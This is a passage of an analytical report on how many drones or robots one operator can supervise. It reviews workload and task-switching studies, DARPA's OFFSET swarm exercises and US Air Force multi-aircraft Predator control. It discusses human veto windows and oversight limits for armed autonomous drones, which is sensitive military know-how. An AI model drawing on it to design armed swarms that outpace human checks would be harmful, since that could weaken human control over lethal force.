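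A floor on busy time could also encourage commanders to assign more drones. An operator with four drones that each need one minute of attention every half hour is busy 13 percent of the time. To meet a floor of 30 percent, a commander could assign nine drones, but the operator would then have more targets to understand and a greater chance that two drones need help at once. Shorter shifts would limit how long operators are underused without adding drones, though they would not change busy time. A commander could also raise busy time by having the operator look at each target more often.

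Adding artificial tasks is riskier. Cummings (2013), in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, tested alerts intended to keep people engaged. Each participant supervised several simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, one with the alerts and one without. The results suggest that alerts can help people who are distracted much of the time, but may not suit those who can concentrate for long periods. In the Tomahawk experiments, many participants put low-priority messages ahead of urgent retargetings. If a force met its minimum workload by sending operators more messages, some might answer those before attending to the weapons.

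## Switching attention between drones and between swarm sizes

Busy time is the total time an operator spends on tasks, but it often excludes the time needed to switch between them. After rerouting one drone, an operator who turns to another must find out where it is, what has changed around it and what it was about to do. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this reorientation separately, but even a few seconds matter because they are needed at every visit. In the earlier ten-drone example, another 15 seconds of reorientation per visit would reduce fan-out to about eight.

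### Coming back to a drone

While attending to one drone, an operator loses track of the others, may forget an unfinished job, and can miss events. The display can make it harder to catch up. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, points out that many existing interfaces spread information over separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps, which the operator has to match up mentally. For example, if a drone is flying south, a lorry that leaves the left edge of its camera picture is moving towards the right of a north-up map.

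Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied what people miss when they look away completely. Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. Six times, they had to go to the next room and spend about two minutes finding places on an online map. When they came back, they dealt with whatever had happened and then listed the critical events they had missed. Some had a timeline of recent events that let them replay what the drone map had shown.

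After two minutes away, students with the timeline detected 90 percent of the events. Those without it detected 75 percent, even though a message log on the screen showed the critical ones in red. A normal switch between drones is less drastic because the others usually stay in view, but the absence can be longer. In the ten-drone timetable described earlier, each drone goes nine minutes between visits.

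Many earlier recovery aids reminded people what they had been doing before an interruption. Scott and colleagues argue that someone supervising drones also needs to know what has changed, because the drones carry on in the meantime. In one of their scenarios, a threat area appeared on a drone's route and moved south while the student was away. The student should have sent the drone around the north side, but could not tell from the current map alone which way the threat was moving.

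The timeline helped people notice such events but did not reliably help them choose the right response to the complex ones. Scott and colleagues report more accurate decisions in simple cases, but the p-value of 0.102 is just above their lenient threshold of 0.1. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes a later study in which a recovery aid made people faster and more accurate in a simulated drone mission.

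### Missing one event while dealing with another

An operator can also miss a change that happens in plain view. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009), 16 young adults each supervised one aerial drone and one ground robot in five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets from the air, sent the ground robot on its way whenever it stopped, answered radio messages, and watched a map of the targets they had already identified. Eight times per mission, a symbol on this map jumped two grid squares, and they were supposed to press the space bar if they noticed.

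They noticed 35.2 percent of the jumps that happened while they were working with the aerial drone, but only 13.3 percent of those that happened when the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed for attention. While working with the aerial drone, they noticed 42.2 percent of the jumps when there were 10 targets to identify and 28.1 percent when there were 20.

The flash always came with a call to switch vehicles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of switching from the distraction of the flash. The flash alone may explain much of the difference. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Durlach in which a closing window cut detection of moved symbols on a military map from 79 to 37 percent. Either explanation is a problem for armed drones, because an alert about one drone may make the operator miss a change near another. Under management by exception, the box that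 opens a veto countdown could have this effect.

In a second experiment with another 16 people, software took over target identification halfway through some missions. People then noticed more changes and reported a lower workload than when they worked without help. The benefit was greatest when the software helped only those who had noticed fewer than half of the changes so far. This suggests that a workload cap could depend on what an operator is noticing as well as how busy the operator is. But the extra benefit is hard to explain, because in the harder missions everyone fell below the threshold and so got help at the same point as when the software helped everyone automatically.

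*Effects of automation and task load on task switching during human supervision* (2010) compared people supervising four or eight robots in a simulated game of capture the flag. People were faster when they repeated a task than when they switched tasks. Switching slowed them no more with eight robots than with four, although someone with eight will probably have to switch more often. Switching took longer when the robots were more automated, perhaps because people had been less involved and had more to catch up on.

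If the same applies to drones, better automation may increase fan-out by less than the formula predicts. If new software doubled the neglect time in the example to 1,080 seconds, fan-out would rise from ten to 19, but only to 13 if the operator also needed an extra 30 seconds to catch up at each visit. The experiment did not measure this catch-up time, because it compared different kinds of task and let people choose when to switch. An operator who has to leave one drone because another is in trouble cannot choose when to switch.

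### Fifteen aircraft to monitor, three to control

How many drones an operator can handle also depends on what the operator has to do with each one. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes a series of Israeli studies with experienced military operators in a simulated control room. In the paper, "supervise" means checking that the aircraft itself is working properly, which is narrower than supervisory control. "Control" includes running the mission and the camera, which is closer to the work of supervising armed drones.

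In the first study, five operators each began by monitoring five aircraft. They checked 13 readings per aircraft against a paper checklist and could see only one aircraft's readings at a time. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, so a full round took 25. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The operators found the work exhausting within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth aircraft.

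The researchers improved the display in several steps, at least a month apart. When it showed all the aircraft at once and marked abnormal readings, operators needed only two minutes per aircraft and detected faults in about five seconds on average. They did about as well with ten aircraft as with five. When the display grouped the readings under four indicators per aircraft, operators felt they were losing control once the 17th aircraft arrived. With a single warning icon per aircraft, they managed 15 to 17 aircraft.

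In the last version, operators could also open a graph showing how a reading had changed over time. They now found the source of a fault in under five minutes in 95 percent of cases, but they could monitor only ten aircraft because diagnosing faults took so much of their attention. The same five people tried every version in order of development, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

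In a second study, ten operators were responsible for both the mission and the cameras. They first tracked a vehicle through a simulated city, sometimes with one drone and sometimes with a linked pair. They kept the camera locked on the vehicle 42 percent of the time with the pair and 31 percent with the single drone. The pair worked almost like one machine, because the operator controlled one camera at a time and the other drone positioned itself automatically. Many operators used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up.

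The same ten operators then had three drones and three jobs: guarding a building with several entrances, following a suspicious vehicle and scanning a shoreline. Each four-minute scenario contained eight events. Seven operators gave up before the end, and the other three only partly succeeded. Because no two events happened at the same time, the main difficulty was probably keeping track of three separate scenes rather than dealing with a queue of urgent tasks.

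Porat and colleagues conclude that one experienced operator can monitor up to 15 aircraft but control no more than three, at the levels of automation and complexity they tested. Even three seems high, because most operators failed when given three separate jobs. A limit of three makes more sense for the researchers' third study, in which all three drones watched the same building and the operator had better tools. The figure of 15 is even less relevant to armed drones, because the operators monitoring the aircraft did not run the cameras or choose targets.

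Porat and colleagues also compare their results with earlier research, but warn that such comparisons are often inaccurate. Operators in those studies could control four or five vehicles when the software needed their approval to act. They could control eight to 12 only under management by exception, in which the software could act without approval. Some of the higher estimates therefore seem to depend on a practice that a rule on human control might be meant to prevent.

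Some missions may also gain little from a high ratio of drones to operators. In a separate simulation under similar urban conditions, which Porat and colleagues cite, using more than four drones barely increased the area covered.

### One operator compared with a team

The third study compared one operator with a team that had one person per drone. Everyone watched a building, reported vehicles entering and leaving, and tracked suspicious ones. Single operators had tools that the teams lacked, including a command that made a camera revisit a list of points.

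| | Two drones: team of two | Two drones: one operator with tools | Three drones: team of three | Three drones: one operator with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle exits | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed vehicle entrances | 3% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed suspicious vehicles | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Repeated reports of the same vehicle | 15% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Time for the mission to stabilise | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

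With two drones, a second operator helped little. Teams found the mission calm, even boring, while single operators found it challenging but manageable. With three drones, teams missed fewer vehicles but often reported the same vehicle more than once. A repeated report is mostly a nuisance in surveillance, but in an armed mission it could lead two operators to attack the same target or make one vehicle look like two.

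Neither single operators nor teams handled four drones well. Some single operators stopped watching the fourth drone, much as one overloaded participant at MIT had given up on a drone. The teams talked constantly, took a long time to coordinate and produced many repeated reports. Adding operators therefore does not automatically restore oversight. Teams also need clear rules or tools for dividing the work, and they lose time switching attention whenever they hand over a drone or a target.

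Porat and colleagues conclude that a single operator does better when the drones watch similar or overlapping scenes, and that a team does better when the scenes are unrelated. The first conclusion is reasonable, at least for two drones. The second is plausible, but every team in the comparison watched a building, and only single operators attempted the three separate jobs. In practice, the researchers aim for two drones per operator, or three when necessary, and would let an operator monitor up to six if the areas are related.

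Their fourth study, with ground robots patrolling a border fence, shows how much combining two kinds of work can hurt performance. When one person drove a robot and another watched its observation camera, the pair took three seconds on average to identify a hazard on the fence and missed 2 percent of hazards. One person doing both jobs took nine seconds and missed 5 percent.

The same three people who had struggled to do both jobs then watched the cameras of five robots without driving any of them. They identified fence hazards in 4.5 seconds and missed 3 percent. Watching five robots was apparently easier than driving and watching one, but three people are too few for a firm conclusion, and they may have benefited from practice. The five robots also needed someone or something to drive them.

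### When a swarm grows or shrinks

The number of drones can also change during a mission if the enemy shoots some down, others run out of power, or reinforcements arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues from the universities of Southampton and Nottingham investigated whether the size of the previous swarm affects how people cope with the next one. They ran two online experiments with a total of 34 participants from Britain and the United States.

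The participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours moving across a map. Two to four seconds into each clip, one drone disappeared. The participants had to name its colour, with about a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, and rate their mental workload from one to seven.

In the first experiment, 16 people saw swarms of four to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the number stayed the same or changed by two. In the second, 18 people saw swarms of eight to 24, with changes of up to 16. The researchers could therefore compare clips with the same swarm size that followed different sizes, such as 12 drones after ten, 12 or 14.

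Adding or removing two drones had little effect on accuracy but affected how hard people found the task. Compared with when the swarm had been the same size all along, people rated their workload the same or higher after a reduction, and the same or lower after an increase. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as workload persisting after a reduction and people easing into a larger swarm. Changes of four drones produced a similar pattern, though it was less clear for reductions.

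A simpler explanation may be that people who rate one clip after another tend to stay close to their previous rating. Someone who has just given 14 drones a five might also give 12 drones a five, even if no mental strain remains. The participants' comments don't show which explanation is right, because several described reductions in swarm size as a relief.

When swarm size changed by eight drones, the differences in reported workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after reductions, compared with swarms that had stayed the same size. This happened in all six possible transitions of eight drones, and the pattern seemed to continue with changes of 12. Hunt and colleagues show standard errors but no significance tests. Each transition in the second experiment has about 54 answers, so if half were correct, the standard error would be roughly seven percentage points. The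 consistent direction of the differences is therefore more convincing than the size of any one of them.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change shocks people into a mental reset, which removes the effect of the previous clip on workload. This explanation needs a new test because they reversed their prediction between versions of the paper. In their April 2026 preprint, they predicted that larger changes would push workload further from its normal level. In the version published in July, they predict a return towards that level, which fits the results better. They describe the hypothesis as supported in both versions.

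Watching the clips is also very different from supervising armed drones. The participants did not give orders, judge targets or return to a drone they had left earlier. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often report a missing drone automatically, and they expect real operators to spend more time assigning tasks and solving new problems. Naming the wrong colour harms nobody, so the experiments cannot show whether people become more careful or more hurried when a mistake could kill someone. The experiments also do not show how long any after-effect lasts, and one that fades within a minute may hardly matter in a mission lasting several hours.

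### What a fixed ratio overlooks

These results still suggest a weakness in a fixed cap on drones per operator. Suppose the cap is 16. One operator has had 16 drones since take-off. Another had eight and has just taken over eight more from a colleague whose equipment failed. Both comply with the cap, but the second operator has eight unfamiliar situations to understand. If each takes 30 seconds, the operator will need four minutes to look at them all, even if the original eight need no attention during that time.

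A force could prepare for this by keeping operators below their maximum. If one person can handle 16 drones and may have to take over a colleague's entire group, each should normally have only eight. The Israeli researchers' aim of two drones per operator, with a third when necessary, also leaves spare capacity. A rule could also limit how many drones an operator takes over at once, or bar the new drones from attacking until the operator has had time to examine their situation.

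Losing drones lowers the ratio of drones to operators but may increase the operator's work. If the enemy shoots down four of 16 drones, the operator has 12 left but must find out what happened, reassign the lost drones' targets and perhaps reroute the others around the threat. Drones that destroy themselves on impact also lower the ratio with every attack, just when the operator needs to check what they hit. If a commander immediately sends replacements because the lower ratio permits it, they may arrive when the operator is busiest.

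A swarm could reassign the lost drones' targets by itself, which would spare the operator much of this work. But the operator might then not know which drone was about to attack which target.

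## One supervisor and more than 100 robots in DARPA's field exercises

DARPA spent four years testing whether swarms could relieve the operator of most of this work. Its programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), funded two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, to build complete systems for directing small drones and ground robots in a city. Both teams claim that one person can direct more than 100 robots, whereas most laboratory estimates go no higher than about a dozen.

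The evidence comes mainly from the last exercise, in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the people who commanded the Raytheon team's swarm and concluded that one person can supervise that many robots. The test was not independent, because Adams was one of the team's lead researchers and had also led the development of the method for measuring workload.

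### The exercise at Fort Campbell

The exercise took place in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army training site. The town was about 300 metres across and had some 45 buildings. In the scenario, an enemy was developing a weaponised contagion in the town, and the swarm had to scout the area, find the main targets and secure them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023), which describes Northrop Grumman's system, reports that the organisers put up 1,901 printed tags, similar to QR codes. The tags stood for things like building signs, bombs, hostile fighters and non-combatants. Some had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a robot that came too close.

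The Raytheon team used commercial rovers and quadcopters, costing between about $750 and $3,900 each, and simulated robots that appeared on the same virtual map. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in an upstairs room and could not see the real robots. Shifts lasted from one to three and a half hours. Adams and colleagues collected data in twelve shifts. Rain forced four of those twelve into a hotel conference room, where the team used only simulated robots.

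Only two people served as commander. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Soldiers with a few weeks' training might therefore do much worse.

### One order for dozens of robots

The commander gave orders called tactics, and a program called the dispatcher usually chose the robots to carry them out. To have a building searched, the commander selected the building and the "Surveil" tactic. The dispatcher then found nearby robots with the right cameras and sent them. Each robot planned its own route, so the commander did not steer it, and drones with low batteries could hand over to fresh ones.

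The team also did much of the planning before the shift. It prepared a mission plan with several phases, and the commander started each phase with a signal. On 16 November, the opening plan contained only eight tactics, but each involved several robots. In Oregon State University's account, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it.

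Northrop Grumman's operator worked in a similar way, sketching orders on a map with a mouse. The software split each order into jobs and announced them to the swarm. The robots sent back bids based on factors such as distance from the job and remaining battery charge, and a central program assigned the work. Taranta and colleagues give an example in which the operator used nine tactics to send out all available robots.

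*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an OFFSET system in which the user gestures on a touchscreen to show how the swarm should be distributed over an area. The software sends this target distribution to every rover. The user makes the same gesture for ten rovers as for 100.

### How the work grows with the size of the swarm

Taranta and colleagues explain the advantage of group orders with command complexity, a measure of how the operator's effort grows as robots are added. They take the measure from earlier work by Lewis and others. Effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if they work independently and the operator orders each one separately, but it can stay almost constant if one order covers the whole group.

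Effort grows faster than the number of robots if the operator also has to coordinate them by hand. Lewis's example is two robots pushing a box, one at each corner. The operator alternates between them, moving each a little at a time, to keep the box straight. Adding robots adds combinations to keep in step. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

The table below uses invented times to show the difference. An order to a single robot takes 30 seconds, and an order to the whole group takes one minute. Coordinating robots by hand adds ten seconds per pair to the time spent on single orders.

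| Robots | Ordered singly | Ordered as a group | Ordered singly and coordinated by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 12.5 minutes |
| 50 | 25 minutes | 1 minute | 3 hours 49 minutes |
| 100 | 50 minutes | 1 minute | 14 hours 35 minutes |

The last column is a worst case, because it assumes that every robot can get in the way of every other. If each robot has to coordinate with only three or four neighbours, the work again grows in proportion to the number of robots, though each robot takes more effort.

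The constant minute in the middle column is also too optimistic, because it assumes that nothing goes wrong. Suppose each robot needs one minute of individual help every 200 minutes. With 100 robots, the commander gets a request every two minutes on average and spends half the time dealing with them. With 200 robots, the requests take up all the commander's time. Group orders raise the limit a great deal, but as long as robots get into trouble one by one, there is still a limit that depends on how reliable they are.

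### Measuring the commander's workload

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software combined these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. This scale is different from busy time, so the threshold of 60 can't be compared with the 70 percent limit.

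The score has five components: thinking, seeing, hearing, speaking and physical effort. Seeing was probably the most important for this job, but the researchers could not measure it because their eye tracker did not fit under the headset. They instead used an average value from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. They did the same for speech in shifts without a usable recording. The noise meter failed in every shift, and the researchers replaced its readings with random values in a realistic range.

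Using a constant value for visual workload hides any moment when the commander had too much to look at. It also makes underload hard to detect. In one shift, the score was about 36 while the commander was only waiting for a colleague to start the mission plan, which counted as a normal workload. Adams and colleagues found no underload in any shift, but they might have missed it with this method.

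Other errors push the workload estimates too high. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, and the software partly counted this as physical effort, so some of the overload readings may reflect nerves. The commanders' own ratings were also lower, averaging 33 out of 100 against about 47 for the estimates. The method seems good enough to show roughly when the work became harder, but the exact share of time above the threshold is less reliable.

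### When the commanders were overloaded

Of 12,181 usable readings, 377 were at or above the threshold, which is 3.1 percent, or about half an hour in 17 hours. (The study gives 3.2 percent, apparently because it divides by the normal readings instead of all readings.) The share varied widely between shifts. For the eight shifts at the training site, it was as follows:

| Shift | Commander | Robots listed for the shift | Readings in overload |
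|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Second | 55 real, 25 simulated | 3.3% |
| 13 November | First | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 14 November | First | 93 real, 118 simulated; later 80 simulated | 0.5% |
| 16 November | Second | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday | Second | Up to 125 simulated; later 81 real, 30 simulated | 6.1% |
| 17 November, afternoon | First | 31 real | 0% |
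| 18 November, morning | Second | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18 November, afternoon | Both | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% (first commander only) |

The number of robots explains little of the overload. The highest share of readings in overload, 9.5 percent, came from a hotel shift with just 26 simulated robots, while another hotel shift with 80 had under 1 percent. At the training site, the second commander was in overload for 5.2 percent of readings and the first for 0.7 percent. Part of that gap comes from the shifts they happened to get, but it suggests that a ratio of robots to supervisor that suits one expert may not suit another.

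The second commander was on shift on 16 November, when a large group of official visitors came to watch. The team wanted to impress them by getting every robot moving at once and keeping as many as possible moving. Many robots blocked each other's paths near the launch area. Commanders normally waited for the robots to sort this out themselves, but this time the commander stepped in early with extra orders. During the 35-minute visit, 16 percent of readings were in overload, compared with 5 percent for the rest of the shift.

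The highest score came seven minutes after the start, when the commander was trying to work out which robots were still stuck and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been neutralised. A later overload lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander counted the robots still active and the drones that needed new batteries. In both cases, the commander had difficulty finding out what had happened to individual robots after a group order.

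The longest overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and occurred the next day, when the radio network kept failing. The team had switched to 30 simulated robots, and the commander was creating orders that the system did not carry out.

The first commander described feeling "red lined" when having to pick each robot by hand because the software could not be relied on to choose them. Both commanders said that picking robots by hand added to their workload. The table of invented times would predict this, since it brings back the work that group orders are meant to remove.

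Oregon State University quotes Adams as saying that the overloads were frequent but lasted only a few minutes at a time. Overloads that short may be harmless when robots are scouting, because most of them can continue or return to base. In an armed mission under management by exception, eight consecutive 30-second veto windows could open and close within the longest overload. The average of 3.1 percent is not very reassuring either, because overload tended to occur when the commander was issuing many orders or something had failed, and an attack could easily involve both.

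### What counts as one person and 100 robots

In the measured shifts with a single commander, the number of real robots in use never reached 100. The team planned to use 118 on 17 November, but network problems prevented it. On 16 November, the commander deployed 103 different robots, including some of the 30 simulated ones. They were not all moving at the same time, since a drone's battery lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

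Simulated robots are also easier to command. They always carried out their orders and could not block each other, so they caused none of the traffic jams that kept the commander busy. But the dispatcher did not distinguish them from real robots when it assigned work, which created a new problem.

Two commanders ran the shift with 140 real robots, dividing the site into an eastern and a western half. The first commander's workload readings never reached overload, and that commander found the work easier than before. The researchers did not measure the second commander's workload, but that commander found the work harder because it involved more talking and working out who had caused what near the boundary.

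Taranta and colleagues report that one operator in Northrop Grumman's demonstration controlled 174 real robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They did not measure the operator's workload, and they suggest a proper user study as future work. The one study that did measure workload used fewer than 100 real robots per commander.

### The crew behind the operator

The operator of those 174 robots had plenty of help. Over several exercises, Taranta and colleagues divided the work into five roles, each with about as much responsibility as they had found one person could handle:

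- The **swarm commander** sets the objectives, makes the plan and changes it as the mission develops, but gives no orders to the robots.
- The **swarm operator** turns the plan into tactics, watches the situation and reports to the commander.
- The **swarm health engineer** monitors the network and the individual robots, and fixes faults remotely.
- The **field operations officer** organises launching, recovery, maintenance and safety.
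- **Field support** staff place the robots, recover them and prepare them for another launch.

At Fort Campbell, one person filled each of the first four roles. Eight or nine people did field support, and an engineer from the radio manufacturer helped with the network. The ratio of robots to people depends on how many of these people one counts.

| People counted | Number of people | Robots per person |
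|---|---|---|
| Operator | 1 | 174 |
| Operator and commander | 2 | 87 |
| Operator, commander and health engineer | 3 | 58 |
| All four core roles | 4 | about 44 |
| Core roles and field support | 12 or 13 | 13 to 15 |
| Whole crew, with the network engineer | 13 or 14 | 12 or 13 |

The whole crew is a fair measure of how many people the swarm needed, but that number will probably fall. Taranta and colleagues expect the swarm to need less field support as the technology matures, and some of the crew were there only to keep the exercise safe. For human control, 58 robots per person seems the most useful figure. The commander decided what the swarm should do, and the health engineer took over much of the fault-finding that overloaded the Raytheon team's commanders. One person doing all three jobs probably could not manage 174 robots, since the team had separated the roles to avoid overloading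 anyone.

The Raytheon team's commander had helpers too. One colleague chose the mission plan and tactics, and might tell the commander to search a particular building. Others ran the dispatcher, changed batteries and watched for accidents. One person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive neutralised drones. The researcher collecting the data also passed on radio messages. Adams and colleagues do not give the size of the crew, so the ratio of robots to people can't be recomputed to include these helpers.

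Both commanders said that talking to colleagues increased their workload, especially when someone kept switching between asking for information and giving new instructions. The Israeli researchers had seen a similar problem in their surveillance teams, which spent much of their time coordinating.

### Printed tags instead of people

None of the robots carried a weapon. A Bluetooth signal simulated a robot's action against an enemy, so attacking the wrong tag could not hurt anyone. The commanders did sometimes choose to attack. In the last shift, one spent a long time trying to bring several drones to a fortified target that a single robot could not neutralise.

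However, they did not have to judge whether a person was a lawful target, because each tag had a fixed meaning that the software looked up. Taranta and colleagues describe tags with a second, smaller tag inside. From a distance, a robot could tell only that it had found a person or an object. When it came closer, it could read the inner tag, which showed whether the person or object was hostile, friendly or harmless. The robot's own software handled most of this process. Outside the exercises, a person's status may remain unclear even when a drone flies close.

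Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system would make more mistakes if it had to recognise real objects, which might increase the commander's workload by an unknown amount. Live video could help the commander check for mistakes, but the team expects even a few feeds to add work. They had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the robots often lost contact, while inside buildings the robots had no connection.

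This gap is serious because the swarm works so quickly. In one run with 100 robots, Northrop Grumman's swarm detected 600 tags in about 20 minutes, or one every two seconds. If one in 20 had been a possible human target and the operator had needed a minute to examine each, the operator would have had 30 minutes of work to do in those 20 minutes, before any other task.

Northrop Grumman's robots also spent most of their time on reconnaissance. They could not position themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team took little part in the later phases, which included the raid. The 1:174 ratio is therefore mostly evidence about supervising scouts, and much weaker evidence about supervising 174 armed drones. It might apply to a force in which 170 drones search and four carry weapons, if somebody has time to examine each target.

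Adams and colleagues conclude that the commanders completed their missions, but they measured workload, stress and fatigue. They did not score how often the swarm attacked the right tags or spared the non-combatants, which would matter in judging a strike. In Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams calls the work a first step towards more data, not a final solution. She was talking mainly about civilian uses such as delivery drones, and her caution should apply more strongly to weapons.

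Some of the commanders' decisions did affect real people, their own colleagues. Before a launch, they had to make sure that everyone was a safe distance from the drones. In one of the first shifts that mixed real and simulated robots, the first commander had to select only the simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The commander later said this was one of two situations that had felt like overload. It was one of the few tasks in which an error could have injured someone, and it required attention to individual machines.

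In the other situation, the position data was delayed. The display was at least half a minute behind, and the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said. A drone moving at ten metres per second covers 300 metres in half a minute, roughly the width of the training site. An operator who approved an attack from such a display could be looking at a street the drone had already left.

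Stopping a swarm can also be difficult. Northrop Grumman's operator had a separate emergency channel that could order every drone to land at once. On the Raytheon team's windiest day, one type of drone began falling almost immediately after launch. The commander wanted to recall all drones of that type, but could not give the order until the position data returned, about six minutes after launch.

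## Armed drones in service, from Predator crews to Ukrainian and Chinese swarms

The robots in DARPA's exercises were unarmed. Years earlier, the US Air Force had tried to put one pilot in charge of several Predators, which are armed. Since then, companies and armed forces have claimed much higher ratios of armed drones to operators, usually with much weaker evidence.

### One pilot for four Predators

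The Predator started as a surveillance drone that sent live video to troops. The Air Force later added a laser designator and Hellfire missiles, so one aircraft could find a target, attack it and check the damage. *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011), a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, reports that the number of Predator and Reaper patrols grew by 660 percent between 2004 and 2009. Each patrol needed a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator around the clock, and the supply of pilots did not keep up.

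One proposed solution was multi-aircraft control, in which one pilot flies several drones at once. A planning briefing by the U.S. Air Force (2009) set the maximum at four aircraft per pilot. It compared three ways of keeping 50 Reaper patrols in the air:

| Arrangement | Pilots | How the number comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 570 | Ten pilots per patrol, plus 70 for seven aircraft in transit |
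| Multi-aircraft control, planned for 2012 | 250 | Five pilots per patrol, who also fly the aircraft in transit |
| Multi-aircraft control with half the patrols automated, no date set | 150 | 125 pilots for 25 patrols, plus 25 to monitor the automated ones |

The second arrangement needs 56 percent fewer pilots than the first. The U.S. Air Force put the reduction from the third at 64 percent, but a drop from 570 pilots to 150 is 74 percent.

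In normal operation, each pilot would have had fewer than four aircraft. Each ground station was to run two patrols and, when necessary, one aircraft in transit. With 57 aircraft in the air and 25 stations, pilots on duty would have averaged 2.3 aircraft each. The slides label the unused control slots "surge capacity", presumably for extra aircraft in a crisis.

In the first operational tests, over southern Nevada, testers flew two Predators at once for two days and then four at once for two more, according to DefenceTalk's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. A single pilot could attack a target with one aircraft while the other three circled the area, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now, the Predator Four-Ship*. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator.

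When one pilot flew four Predators, each drone still had its own sensor operator, so the crew was five people instead of the eight that separate crews would have needed. In the MIT experiment, one person had to do everything for all four drones. A cap on drones per pilot would treat the two arrangements as equal, although the Predator crew could give each target far more attention.

### When one of the four enters combat

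A pilot can concentrate on an attack only as long as the other three aircraft can safely circle without attention. This was possible in the tests, but in a war, a second aircraft might find a target or develop a fault during the attack.

McGrogan and Schneider used a computer simulation to estimate the pilot's workload in such situations, modelling quiet surveillance, strikes, emergencies and handovers between crews. The model adds up the demands of the tasks a pilot is doing at any moment, with a penalty when tasks compete for the same kind of attention. Watching two displays at once, for example, is harder than watching one while listening to the radio. Workload can therefore rise faster than the number of aircraft.

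Based on feedback from serving drone pilots, they set the saturation threshold at 60. Above that level, a pilot's performance may decline if the workload lasts. (The DARPA exercises also used a threshold of 60, but on a different scale, which stopped at 100.)

With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the simulated pilot's workload was below 25 for 91 percent of the time and never reached saturation. Conflicts between tasks increased rapidly from the third aircraft on. With four aircraft, the pilot was above the threshold 21 percent of the time even on quiet missions, equivalent to about an hour and 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift. When McGrogan and Schneider added dynamic events, workload regularly exceeded 100, which they call unmanageable.

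Much of this excess came from communication. The commanders in DARPA's exercises also found that talking to colleagues added to their workload, so better flight automation alone would probably not have solved the pilot's problem.

These figures are predictions from a model of the Predator as it was in 2011, not measurements of pilots flying four aircraft in combat. They also describe only workload, so they don't show how often an overloaded pilot would attack the wrong target. But the model's main prediction is believable, because the plan to use fewer pilots depended on most patrols being quiet most of the time.

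When one of a pilot's aircraft enters combat, the Air Force could hand the others to another pilot, but this would require pilots in reserve. If five of the 25 stations had a patrol in combat at the same time, it would need five more pilots at short notice, each taking over aircraft they had not been monitoring. The more often patrols turned into attacks, the smaller the saving would be.

### Back to one pilot per aircraft

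The U.S. Air Force did not make the lasting change it had planned for 2012. *RPA Vector* (2014), its 25-year plan for remotely piloted aircraft, still lists more autonomy to reduce the pilot's workload among the things future aircraft need. When the service later released a plan for small drones, Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed its remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, still described an arrangement in which one pilot controlled one aircraft. He said that people physically flying Predators and Reapers "can't happen in the future", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*. He wanted one pilot to command a fleet of small, largely autonomous drones, with a human still making the decisions about airstrikes.

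Workload is a plausible reason multi-aircraft control did not become normal practice. The drones were in heavy demand in Iraq and Afghanistan, where a quiet patrol could turn into an attack. This explanation is inferred from the simulation and is not the Air Force's own.

The potential saving was also small compared with the whole organisation. In 2014 the U.S. Air Force estimated that drone operations would need more than 9,900 people by 2017, including the analysts who process the footage. The 320 pilots that might be saved, according to the 2009 briefing, would be about 3 percent of that number.

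Air Force Special Operations Command has since revived the idea in a different form. In January 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the command had flown three Reapers with one crew as it prepared for a war against an opponent of similar strength.

### Drones that accompany fighter jets

The US Air Force also wants fighter pilots to direct drones from the cockpit, through a programme called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, used a planning assumption of two drones per fighter to help the service estimate how many drones to buy. The figure was not a finding about how many drones a pilot can supervise.

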